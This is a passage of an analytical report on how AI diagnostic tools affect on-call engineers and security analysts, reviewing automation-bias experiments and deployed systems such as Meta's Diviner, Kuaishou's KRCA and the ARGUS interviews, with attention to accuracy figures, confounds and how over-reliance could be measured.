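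The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. It shows that people learned less about something new, but it doesn't show that experts forget what they know. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that do the whole task, because the person then doesn't even have to think about what to ask. On-call tools increasingly work this way. In the first two pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, until the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens. Anyone planning a trial with engineers could face the same problem.

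There is less evidence about longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that people in controlled experiments repeatedly perform better while using AI, but show flat or lower performance afterwards without it. It adds that this does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies collect data on what people produce with AI, which is little help in measuring what they could do alone.

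Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied AI's effect on skill using the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. The site doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries while debugging. Yao argues that AI harms skill when it replaces practice and may speed up learning when it complements practice, and that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while differing in what they have learned. Tests that prohibit AI appear to reveal the difference. A team's incident records would also fail to show how well its engineers can diagnose faults without AI. Reliability engineers disagree about how much manual skill is worth keeping, but a manager who wanted to measure it would have to watch people diagnose some faults without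 the AI.

### How far the results carry over to on-call work

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to on-call engineers than their size. The high error rates in the trials are more realistic than they look. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the best agent in SREGym was wrong almost as often. Working conditions differ more than error rates do between the trials and on-call work, and some of the differences put engineers at a disadvantage.

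On-call engineers often find out within minutes that they were wrong. The shop's engineer rolled back the 14:09 release and saw that payments were still failing, whereas a radiologist may not learn for months that a mammogram was misread. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that such feedback matters. It re-analysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants learned how their decisions had turned out, and with negative synergy when they did not. Most of the studies gave no such feedback. Other differences between the studies may explain the result, but the result is a reason to expect engineers to learn a tool's weaknesses faster than the nurses could.

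Engineers can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback during an incident. If the AI wrongly attributes errors to an overloaded payment service, and the errors stop when the engineer switches off fraud scoring to reduce the load, the diagnosis looks correct. If the AI wrongly reports that a service is healthy, the engineer gets no feedback on that mistake for as long as they believe it and look elsewhere.

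Many on-call remedies are easy to undo. An engineer who rolls back a release can deploy it again if the rollback doesn't help, whereas a doctor who overlooks a growth has usually sent the patient home. Trying a doubtful remedy is more reasonable in an incident than in a clinic, so an engineer who acts on a wrong diagnosis isn't necessarily showing the same bias as a radiologist who copies a wrong rating. This doesn't hold for deleting data, and even a restart can erase memory contents that would have revealed the cause.

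Incidents tend to involve more than one person, but a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error in Skitka's second flight experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked as pilot and co-pilot. Across both groups, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. However, the co-pilots were also busy with 75 multiplication problems and watched the same screen as the pilots. Engineers who join an incident from another team usually bring their own dashboards and know things that the first engineer doesn't.

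A colleague helps more when they judge the diagnosis independently. If two engineers each independently catch half of all wrong diagnoses, together they catch 75%. If both start from the same AI report and tend to miss the same errors, the figure falls towards 50%. Skitka's pairs resemble the second case, and so would an incident channel in which the AI posts its diagnosis before anyone else posts.

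Unlike most participants in these experiments, engineers can also query the system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of AI diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. An engineer who doubts a diagnosis can fetch another trace, and a good one can show whether the diagnosis is right. But getting that evidence takes effort, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Skitka's students had the right answer on the same screen, and they would hardly have been more careful if they had needed to search for it.

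On-call engineers face less familiar faults than the flight students did, and this is the hardest difference to allow for. The students handled 100 events of three kinds and had practised each kind beforehand. A good on-call team repairs the causes of its outages, so many of the faults it meets are new to it. The SREGym tests showed that AI diagnosis gets much worse on such faults.

Engineers are also worse at diagnosing new faults, which could make automation bias look smaller than it did among the nurses. The nurses' performance fell so much because they could judge the same cases well on their own. A wrong diagnosis does less harm when the engineer has no idea what is wrong. Similarly, Bono's false "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on how analysts judged emails that about half of the unaided analysts also misjudged. By that reasoning, the largest losses would come from ordinary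 faults that an engineer would have recognised at once without the AI's wrong diagnosis.

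## Results from AI diagnosis systems in use

Companies that use AI to diagnose live incidents mostly report that incidents end much sooner. At Meta, incidents ended in about half the time when engineers had help from the company's diagnostic agent, although the agent found the exact cause in fewer than half of the cases Meta scored. These results cover real faults and engineers who know their own services, which most benchmarks and experiments lack. But the companies did not randomly assign AI help to incidents, so other factors may explain part of the difference.

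Earlier systems did narrower jobs. RCACopilot, which Chen and colleagues first described in 2023, assigned Microsoft incidents to categories of cause and was right up to 77% of the time. Microsoft had by then used RCACopilot's data-collection routines for over four years, but only one team had used the language model, for a few months. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that narrowed thousands of code changes to five possible causes. In tests on past investigations, the five included the true cause 42% of the time. Meta warned that wrong suggestions could mislead engineers, and its system withheld low-confidence answers.

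### How Diviner investigates an incident

Diviner, Meta's newer agent, has supported several thousand incidents, several hundred of them severe. It only gives advice, and engineers choose the remedy.

Engineers who know a service write individual checks for Diviner, called skills, and workflows that list the checks to run for a class of incident. When an alert arrives, a lead agent identifies the affected services and period, picks a workflow and looks up similar past incidents. It then gives separate questions to worker agents, which query the telemetry in parallel. As results arrive, the lead agent marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and chooses the next questions. When it proposes a conclusion, a review agent checks the claims against the recorded evidence and returns unsupported ones as new questions. If time runs out, Diviner reports what it has found and lists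 the gaps.

Meta's software enforces the rule that a failed query is not evidence, so the model cannot ignore the rule. The software records whether each query succeeded and accepts only valid results as evidence. It never adds text written by the model to the stored evidence.

The rule doesn't prevent mistakes when a valid query covers too short a period, as in the shop's search for changes after 14:05. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can choose the wrong query or misread a valid result. Their system records the query's time range, so an engineer can at least spot the mistake afterwards.

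### How often Diviner is right

After an incident, a language model scores Diviner's saved investigation against the cause that engineers established. Two experts independently scored a sample to check the model's scores. Meta leaves out incidents without a reliable known cause, so the scores may not apply to the most puzzling ones.

Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. An exact answer had to name the specific mechanism, not just the affected component. Groundedness, a score for how well the evidence supported Diviner's claims and reasoning, averaged 80%. This does not mean that 80% of reports were free of unsupported claims.

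| Type of cause | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware, network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic and scaling | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slow performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Too little capacity | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code changes and defects | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Publishing of machine-learning models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| Memory leaks, exhausted resources | 30% | 45% | 66% |
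| Product experiments | 25% | 36% | 62% |

No category has a groundedness score above 80%, so the overall average of 80% probably covers a somewhat different set of incidents.

Diviner did best where the telemetry shows the chain of causes directly. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of its weakness on product experiments to missing data, such as a history of which users got which version and when.

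Diviner gave a useful direction in fewer than half of the model publishing cases, but groundedness averaged 72%. Some of its reports must therefore have pointed engineers in the wrong direction while citing evidence that largely supported their individual claims. This should worry an engineer who has to judge the reports, because following the links in such a report would confirm most of its claims.

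Ghosh and colleagues also replayed past incidents to compare Diviner with a general-purpose agent built on the same Claude model. Diviner scored 30% for exact causes, 11 percentage points higher than the general-purpose agent (95% interval 3 to 20), and finished in about half the time. Its groundedness was 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta's production version of Diviner scored 11 points higher on groundedness than the general-purpose agent, but the test does not show which of that version's features caused the improvement.

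### Why incidents could end sooner without an exact cause

Ghosh and colleagues report the largest improvement for groups of incidents in services whose experts had written their own skills and workflows. In these groups, time to mitigation was about 52% lower with Diviner (95% interval 45.7% to 57.9%). Without this custom onboarding, it was 0% to 10% lower.

An engineer can often end an incident without knowing its exact cause. If errors affect only one region, the engineer can send users' traffic elsewhere before anyone knows what is wrong. A diagnosis that points in the right direction also helps the engineer decide which team to call. Even a wrong hypothesis can help if testing it rules out something the engineer would have investigated anyway. ZenML's *AI Agents for Autonomous Incident Investigation and Mitigation in Large-Scale Infrastructure*, which summarizes a talk about what appears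 to be the same system or a related one, attributes this last argument to a Meta engineer.

Diviner's answers also come early. In about 100 recent incidents, it typically produced its first useful hypothesis after 7 minutes, and across all completed investigations it typically reached a conclusion after 15 minutes. Meta now starts some investigations on weaker warning signs, before an incident is serious enough to alert an engineer, which typically makes the output available about half an hour sooner. In 40% of the incidents where Meta compared early and ordinary investigations, the early one had produced its output before the ordinary one would have started.

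These advantages don't clearly explain a 52% reduction. According to ZenML, the Meta engineer said that incidents took nine hours to mitigate on average, and that engineers used to spend 30 to 45 minutes gathering data. Halving a nine-hour incident saves four and a half hours, but faster data gathering and a half-hour head start can explain only about an hour of that saving. The rest would have to come from investigating fewer wrong causes, reaching the right team sooner, or differences between the incidents.

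Diviner's accuracy raises the same doubt. If every exact answer also counts as a useful direction, 40% of the scored investigations produced neither. If those incidents took as long as they would have without AI, the other 60% would have to take about 87% less time for the average to fall by 52%. This is only a rough check, because the scored incidents are not the same set as the timed ones. It suggests that Diviner either helps a great deal when it helps, or isn't responsible for the whole reduction.

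Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. Much of the time saved may therefore have been waiting time, such as waiting for an expert from another team to join.

### What else could explain Meta's figures

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in adoption, incident mix, staffing and telemetry quality may affect their comparison. The narrow interval around 52% reflects only chance variation, so it doesn't account for these differences.

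The mix of incidents alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose easy incidents take 30 minutes and hard ones 180, with or without AI. If 80% of assisted incidents are easy but only 40% of unassisted ones are, assisted incidents average 60 minutes and unassisted ones 120. The AI then appears to halve the time although it has no effect. The mix could also make AI appear to lengthen incidents, because engineers may turn to it mainly when they are stuck, and a long incident leaves more time to ask for help.

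Meta's result depends on which incidents are compared. Across several thousand incidents, the typical assisted incident took roughly 67% less time than the typical unassisted one. The 52% figure comes from narrower comparisons of incidents before and after a group of services had its own skills and workflows.

Part of the improvement may come from the knowledge that experts put into these skills. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes an older Meta system in which engineers write their investigation steps as ordinary programs. When an alert fires, the system automatically runs the right program and attaches its findings. More than 300 teams use it, and it runs 50,000 analyses a day. Somani and colleagues report that the system cut average resolution time by 20%, and by over 80% for some teams.

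That result is also observational, but it suggests that a company can shorten incidents by writing down what its experts know, even if no language model reads it. Diviner's small gains without onboarding fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the teams that wrote skills were already improving in other ways. To isolate the language model's contribution, Meta would have to give some teams the checks as fixed programs and others the same checks with Diviner.

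### Kuaishou's higher accuracy

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reports that its system is right far more often than Diviner. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system searches a network of more than 200,000 services. It starts at the interface that raised the alert and follows calls to other services, keeping those whose errors or delays best explain the caller's. It then takes the three most suspicious services and arranges their abnormal metrics according to a template of plausible causes and effects. For example, a surge in traffic can overload a processor, which can slow responses. Specialised agents check these causal links against further data, and a main agent writes the report.

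Between October 2025 and March 2026, KRCA correctly named both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. Most of its errors occurred either because services lacked important metrics, so the search stopped too early, or because several services failed at once, which hid the path of the original fault.

Kuaishou's 82% and Meta's 45% measure different things. Kuaishou's standard accepts a broad type of failure, such as "processor overload" or "slow database queries". In the shop's incident, KRCA could probably succeed by naming the address service and giving exhausted connections as the type of failure, whereas Diviner would have to identify the lowered limit. Kuaishou's standard is therefore closer to Meta's "useful direction", which Diviner reached in 60% of cases.

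Kuaishou and Meta also counted different kinds of incidents. Kuaishou included only "system-related" ones, such as traffic surges, overloaded processors, database problems and failures in services that other services depend on. Meta's average includes incidents involving product experiments and faulty machine-learning models, on which Diviner does much worse.

Kuaishou's way of establishing the true cause may also favour KRCA. The engineers responsible for each service determined the cause after KRCA had sent its report. If the report influenced them, some of its mistakes would have counted as correct. In a separate test on 300 failures, a dedicated team of five engineers established the causes. KRCA's first answer named the right service in 88% of those cases and the right type of failure in 79%, so it was right about both in at most 79%. The slightly higher figure from live incidents could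 be due to easier incidents or to the reports' influence on the engineers.

Jiang and colleagues report that the average time to locate a root cause, not including repair, fell from about 52 minutes before KRCA to 11.8 minutes afterwards. In one incident, a crash in a storage service spread through three layers of services and made recommendations unavailable. KRCA diagnosed it in about 5 minutes, while similar incidents had typically taken 30.

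The average times suggest that engineers may check KRCA's reports only briefly. If the 18% of incidents that KRCA misdiagnosed still took 52 minutes each, the correctly diagnosed ones must have averaged only about 3 minutes to bring the overall average to 11.8. KRCA needed almost two and a half minutes per report in tests, which would leave about half a minute for a person to read and check it. Perhaps engineers accepted correct reports almost at once, or perhaps the later incidents were easier and even the misdiagnosed ones went faster. Kuaishou could clarify this by publishing separate times for right and wrong diagnoses.

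### A similar improvement that the company doesn't credit to AI

Before-and-after comparisons like Kuaishou's can't separate the effect of a new tool from the effects of other changes in the same period, which can be large. At Krafton, the South Korean company behind the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, average repair time fell from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. This 81% reduction is slightly larger than Kuaishou's 77%. Average detection time fell from 8.8 to 1.6 minutes.

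Krafton uses AI to help with debugging and to draft reports, but one of its engineers, Junghun Kim, said the improvement came from the company's response platform, "not some sort of AI magic". Krafton had spent nine years refining how it handles incidents, and had merged five monitoring tools into one and changed how its teams work together during an incident. Kim may underestimate the AI's share, since Krafton has not measured it separately. But if Krafton had introduced a diagnostic agent at the start of those nine years, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the agent look extremely effective.

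Krafton limits AI to assisting engineers for now. Kim explained that AI can still misjudge an incident, and that hard-to-undo actions would be too risky.

### Amazon's runbook study

A comparison can also mislead if it has no data from before the tool was introduced. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a study of an AI assistant on a team of eight on-call engineers. At least one of the two researchers was from Amazon Web Services. Over 17 weeks, the assistant commented on 232 tickets, typically within 36 seconds. It searched the team's runbooks and logs, then suggested a cause and next steps. In the second phase, another agent compared the assistant's first comment with what the engineers had done and proposed improvements to the runbooks.

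D'Antonio and Xie write that incidents were resolved faster and that resolution times trended downwards. But the assistant was active from the first week, so they had no earlier period to compare with. Their weekly figures also show no lasting fall in the average number of days that tickets raised by automatic alarms were open.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
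| Phase 1 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | – |
| Phase 2 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

In the first phase, the times peaked in week 3, when 11 tickets were open for a combined 142 days, and then fell. In the second phase they showed no clear trend, and weeks 7 and 8 were the slowest. From the first phase to the second, the average rose from 4.2 to 4.7 days for alarm tickets and from 7.8 to 9.6 days for tickets from customers.

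These figures don't show that the assistant slowed the team down. The number of tickets doubled between the phases, from 77 to 155, and one incident can create several tickets. A ticket can also stay open for days after the service has recovered. D'Antonio and Xie say they would have liked to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system did not record it.

The proposed runbook improvements did not lead to more frequent updates. Engineers made 28 updates in the first phase and 21 in the second, according to the weekly figures, even though the second phase had more tickets. D'Antonio and Xie suggest that busy weeks left less time for documentation.

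Their examples of mistakes show more about how engineers used the advice. When an internal software library caused a new kind of failure, the assistant found a loosely related runbook that did not help, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition. In another case, the AI proposed adding a check of a log file that did not exist, and a reviewer rejected the change. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier comments, because they can lead it to repeat a bad solution.

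They count it as a benefit that engineers given the same suggestions tended to settle on similar solutions. This makes the team more predictable when the suggestions are right, but it could lead every engineer on the rota to make the same mistake when the suggestions are wrong.

### What security analysts asked a chatbot

Usage logs show what people want from an AI, but not whether it helps them. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts at the company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over the ten months from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts used it voluntarily during their normal work. The model had no access to the company's systems, so they had to paste in whatever they wanted to ask about.

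Analysts asked about commands in 31% of the queries, usually what a command found in the telemetry would do. They asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, in another 22%, and about code in 11%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted help understanding the evidence and preferred to make the decision themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that took part in the research, plans a follow-up that will compare two years of logs with analysts' accounts.

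The 4% figure may understate the AI's influence on decisions. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. Telling an analyst that a command is trying to log in without a password is close to giving a verdict. Analysts may also have asked for fewer verdicts because the model lacked the surrounding data and company rules barred them from sharing confidential information.

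One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the tool only lightly. Of the 13 who stopped within two months, nine showed no sign of frustration, but one gave up after two wrong answers in a row. Other analysts kept using the tool for months despite errors. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or whether investigations became faster or more accurate, so they can't say which analysts relied on the AI appropriately.

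On-call engineers have less choice than these analysts did, because Diviner, KRCA and Amazon's assistant deliver a diagnosis whether or not anyone asks for one. An engineer who would only have asked what a log message meant still gets a diagnosis.

Studies of people using such tools at work are rare in security too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small share used evidence from real operations.

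### The records that would reveal automation bias

None of these companies has published how often its engineers acted on a wrong diagnosis, though D'Antonio and Xie describe a few of their assistant's mistakes. Meta knows which of Diviner's scored diagnoses missed the cause and how long incidents took, but it reports the two separately, as does Kuaishou. A 52% reduction in time to mitigation could come from engineers catching nearly every wrong diagnosis, or from engineers accepting them all and losing little time because the wrong remedies are quick to undo.

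Companies could compare how long incidents take to resolve after right and wrong diagnoses, but to learn how the diagnoses affected engineers, they would also need to know what each engineer saw, checked and did. Hard incidents take longer, and the AI is also more likely to misdiagnose them, so incidents with wrong diagnoses would probably take longer even if no engineer read the diagnoses.

| What to record | What it would show |
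|---|---|
| When the diagnosis appeared and when the engineer opened it | Whether it could have influenced the first decision |
| What the engineer suspected beforehand | Whether the diagnosis changed the engineer's mind |
| Which telemetry the engineer opened afterwards | Whether the engineer looked for evidence against it |
| The first remedy and when the engineer tried it | Whether the engineer acted on the diagnosis |
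| The cause and all affected services, according to a reviewer who has not seen the diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete |

Much of this information is already in chat channels, monitoring tools and deployment systems, but engineers seldom write down what they suspected before they saw the AI's diagnosis. A company could address this by running the AI on every incident and hiding its diagnosis from the engineer in a random half. Comparing the hidden diagnoses with the engineers' own would show how often engineers reach the same wrong conclusion as the AI without seeing its answer.

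Suppose engineers act on 35% of the wrong diagnoses they see, and would have tried the same remedy in 15% of cases without seeing the diagnosis. Seeing the AI's diagnosis then accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points.

Detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 73 wrong diagnoses in each half. If 40% of investigations produce neither the cause nor a useful direction, as Meta's scores suggest, that would require about 365 incidents in total. Meta has already used Diviner on several thousand incidents. Amazon's team of eight, which had 232 tickets in 17 weeks, would need at least half a year to reach 365, and longer if several tickets belonged to one incident.

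Hiding a good diagnosis could prolong an outage, so a company might limit the trial to minor incidents, or delay the diagnosis by ten minutes instead of withholding it. During the delay, the company could see which telemetry the engineers open first on their own and, in some incidents, which remedy they try. But a delay would miss part of the effect, because engineers who have already formed a view may anchor less on the AI's diagnosis.

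## What engineers and analysts say they trust

In interviews, on-call engineers tend to say that they trust an AI to find out what is wrong but not to fix it. Security analysts say they worry most about colleagues who stop checking. These answers help explain why people check a diagnosis or skip the check, which incident records rarely show. But the false engine-fire experiment with pilots showed that such answers are a poor guide to how often people check.

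### Six engineers and the ARGUS reports

Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers at the company where they built and tested ARGUS. One handled about 30 incidents a month, while another, a manager, now saw only the aftermath. Each read several of ARGUS's reports on the ten staged faults. All six used the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

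The quality of the reports only partly supports this division. Two raters scored all ten, and an on-call engineer from the company settled their disagreements and corrected some scores they had agreed on.

| What the raters looked for | Fully met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis names the specific fault | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The evidence supports every claim about the cause | 7 | 3 | 0 |
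| An engineer could carry out the fixes as written | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The only outright failures were among the fixes. In one case, ARGUS suggested looking for a software image in Amazon's registry, although the image came from another registry, Docker Hub. In another, it proposed vague connection checks, including one on a password store that appeared nowhere in the evidence. Still, the difference between eight fully correct diagnoses and seven fully usable fixes is small, and ARGUS investigated each fault only once.

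Engineers may doubt fixes more than diagnoses because they have an obvious moment to check a fix, just before they run the command, and no such moment for a diagnosis. In the online shop, an engineer who distrusts fixes would check that a rollback command named the right release and was safe to run. The command could pass both checks even if the release had nothing to do with the failure.

The scoring also showed that a diagnosis can look better than it is. One diagnosis named a crashing component but missed the component's reference to a configuration file. Both raters, with no outage to distract them, gave it full marks before the on-call engineer lowered the score.

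### When trust in the diagnosis becomes a risk

Four of the engineers discussed cases where ARGUS fell short, and every failure they cited came from data it couldn't reach. In one case, a clean-up policy in AWS had deleted the software image. An engineer who fully trusted the report that the image would not load might re-upload it, and the policy could then delete it again.

Senja and colleagues conclude that ARGUS is limited more by its access to data than by the model's reasoning. The interviews are weak evidence for this, because engineers can report only the failures they noticed. Someone eventually notices when data is missing, but engineers may record a plausible diagnosis that blames the wrong release as the cause, especially if the errors happen to stop after that release is rolled back.

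An incomplete diagnosis can still save time. After reading about the missing image, one engineer skipped the usual checks and went straight to the AWS console. Another said a report let them assess an alert outside working hours and decide whether to escalate it, without opening a laptop.

Trusting the diagnosis while doubting the recommended fixes offers little protection when a wrong diagnosis leads the engineer to do nothing. An engineer who opens the AWS console sees more evidence and may discover that the diagnosis is wrong. But if the report wrongly suggests that a failure can wait until morning, the engineer goes back to sleep without looking at any further evidence, and there is no recommended fix to arouse suspicion.

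### The confidence label and the time saved

The engineers disagreed about the confidence label. Two found it useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One engineer with experience of high-stakes incidents feared that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several wanted the software to lower the label when evidence was missing, but never to raise it above what the evidence supported.

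The label describes how well the evidence was collected, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Under the published rule, seven of the ten test reports would get the top label, "Very High", and three would get the next one down, "High". All three "High" diagnoses earned full marks for correctness, but only five of the seven "Very High" ones did. Ten reports are too few to show that the label misleads people, but they show no sign that a diagnosis with a higher label is more likely to be correct.

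Lowering the label when evidence is missing would work only if the software could detect what was missing. ARGUS had no connection to AWS, so it never queried AWS, and no failed query could lower the label.

The list of failed queries stays hidden until the engineer clicks to open it. Four of the six engineers already found the reports too dense to read under stress, and they asked for changes such as a one- or two-sentence summary at the top. Such changes would make the reports easier to use, but would also make it easier to read only the conclusion.

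The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults in a messaging system and two to five minutes on routine ones. One engineer with 15 years' experience but only three months at the company said a report explained an unfamiliar system well enough for them to identify the next step. A senior engineer said the tool added little when they already recognised the alert.

Nobody timed these savings, and the engineers were judging a tool developed within their own company. If the estimates are roughly right, the AI needs to be much more accurate on routine faults than on unfamiliar ones. If a wrong diagnosis adds 25 minutes, the AI has to be right more than 88% of the time to shorten incidents on average for routine faults, where a right diagnosis saves 3.5 minutes, and more than 50% of the time for unfamiliar faults, where it saves 25. But a wrong diagnosis of an unfamiliar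 fault probably adds more time, because the engineer is less likely to recognise the mistake. If it adds an hour, the AI has to be right more than about 71% of the time.

### Evidence that engineers can check

Larger surveys have found a similar preference for help with diagnosis over automatic repair. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 101 developers answered questions about infrastructure and operations. About 41% wanted help at the start of an incident to identify the affected services, likely changes and similar past incidents. Respondents did not want an AI to change production systems without human oversight. Practitioners in *What Should I Do?* (2026) accepted AI-drafted remedies but wanted an explanation and the right to approve any change, although approval helps only if the person giving it would notice a mistake.

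*Log-Insight* (2026) describes engineers who at first hesitated to act on AI-written summaries during outages. According to the operations team, the engineers adopted the tool mainly because they could verify its evidence. For each clue, the tool's report shows how often a value, such as a machine's address, appears in the logs of failed requests and of successful ones. Engineers can check these figures in the log database before they act. Even those who trusted the overall conclusion used the figures to understand the incident and choose their next step.

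This kind of comparison could have removed the reason to suspect the shop's 14:09 release. If every checkout server was running the new version by 14:11, its version number would appear in all the successful requests as well as all the failed ones. A report that mentioned only the failed requests would make the release look like the cause. However, the account of the tool's adoption comes from the people who built it and does not show how often engineers caught a wrong diagnosis.

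### Security analysts' fear of missed attacks

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who worked in security operations centres at 17 organisations. They included analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. They rated five risks: hallucination, bias, data leaks, declining performance over time and overreliance. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

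SOC staff have long complained that false alarms waste their time. With AI, these practitioners were more afraid that an analyst would accept a false all-clear. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief said. In Bono's phishing trial, false all-clears caused the harm, which suggests they are right to worry about this error in particular.

One manager said that when the AI works well, people might skip a review because it is easier, then skip another, until the model is making decisions nobody meant to hand over. Others attributed overreliance to time pressure, exhaustion, convincing explanations and a weaker sense of responsibility when the decision is shared with an AI. A few admitted they did not always verify the output. The true number may be higher, since people may overstate how carefully they check. The researchers defined overreliance for the participants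 before asking them to rate it, which may have made it seem more important.

Some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot the AI's errors, but others thought the AI was most useful to junior staff. ARGUS poses a similar problem, because the engineers expected it to save the most time on the systems they knew least.

Most participants wanted the AI to err towards false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. This would leave people with more to check. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft because the transfers were large and encrypted, and the model had no record that they were scheduled. In on-call work, an equally cautious AI might list every service that could have caused the failure. It would be less likely to rule out the shop's address service by mistake, but the engineer would still have to do most of the search.

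These organisations adopted AI despite their concerns. Participants said they had to keep up with competitors and with attackers who were also using it. "There's no turning back now," one engineer said. They rarely used the safeguards they recommended. Nearly all mentioned letting the model retrieve relevant documents and data before answering, but only one reported doing so. People who volunteer for interviews about language models may be unusually keen on them, so other SOCs may be less eager to adopt them.

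### Fourteen months inside a SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) could compare what analysts said with what they did. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations center for about 14 months and built an AI assistant called the Companion. It gathered evidence about an alert and drafted the report that an analyst files to close the case. Other experienced analysts could use it during the last four months. The researchers examined 108 cases from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of them.

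Analysts reused at least part of the AI's text in 91% of cases, but they kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Measuring only text reuse would overestimate how often analysts accept the AI's judgment. Many of the changed verdicts depended on local knowledge. In 15 cases, the Companion gave an uncertain assessment of traffic through a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices and closed the cases as harmless.

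Banstola and colleagues say that such corrections seem to ease the concern about analysts trusting AI too much. But in all seven outright disagreements, the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless. According to the study, analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts. Perhaps all 38 were right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody checked them independently. The study shows that analysts correct an AI's false alarms, but not that they would catch an attack the AI missed. A useful next step would be to have other analysts investigate those 38 alerts without seeing the AI's drafts.

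The analysts caught one invented detail, a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of the Companion's searches. An analyst exposed the error by asking where the domain came from. In 26 cases, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may have known enough to settle the question, but later readers could not see that the AI had been unsure.

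Analysts at first used the Companion for only three cases in more than four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the sources it had consulted, its share of the SOC's cases rose to 48% in the last four weeks. Banstola and colleagues attribute the increase to easier checking, because a model that produces only text cannot invent a screenshot. But analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the feature also saved them work, and they might have used the Companion more without trusting it more. A screenshot also doesn't prove that the AI drew the right conclusion from it.

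The three main users all said that the Companion saved time.

| Analyst | Own estimate without AI | Median time with AI | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10–20 min | 9.9 min | About half |
| A3 | About 15 min, up to an hour if new | 7.6 min | About 40% |
| A5 | 8 min if routine, 20–30 min if complex | 20.6 min | 10 min per case |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%, but nobody had timed the analysts without AI. The times with AI include interruptions, so the real saving could also be larger than the comparison suggests. People can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. In the conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed cites a study in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been 20% faster.

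Near the end of the study, analyst A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Practitioners disagree about whether this dependence is a problem.

### The dispute over manual skill

Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial technology company Chime, argues that engineers must keep practising because, as Bainbridge also warned, unused skills fade. He says engineers need their own understanding of a system to notice when an AI is wrong, and that junior engineers who always ask the AI may never develop it. He recommends simulations and "game days", in which a team practises handling failures, often ones it has caused on purpose. He also wants engineers to tell the person coordinating an incident whenever they use AI.

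One of the stories he gathered from people across the industry shows why. A company was running two versions of the same service, one written in Java and one in Go. The Go version mishandled an unusual case, so the responders asked an AI to translate the relevant Java code into Go. They knew little Go and struggled to review the result, which had no tests. The new code caused a second incident. Reed thinks this probably made the original incident two to three times as long, but says he can't prove it. He believes that if the coordinator had known about the AI, they would have looked for someone who knew Go.

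The story supports telling the coordinator more strongly than it supports preserving skills. The team did not know Go before it turned to the AI, so AI had not eroded that skill. The story also involves a faulty repair from the AI, not a wrong diagnosis.

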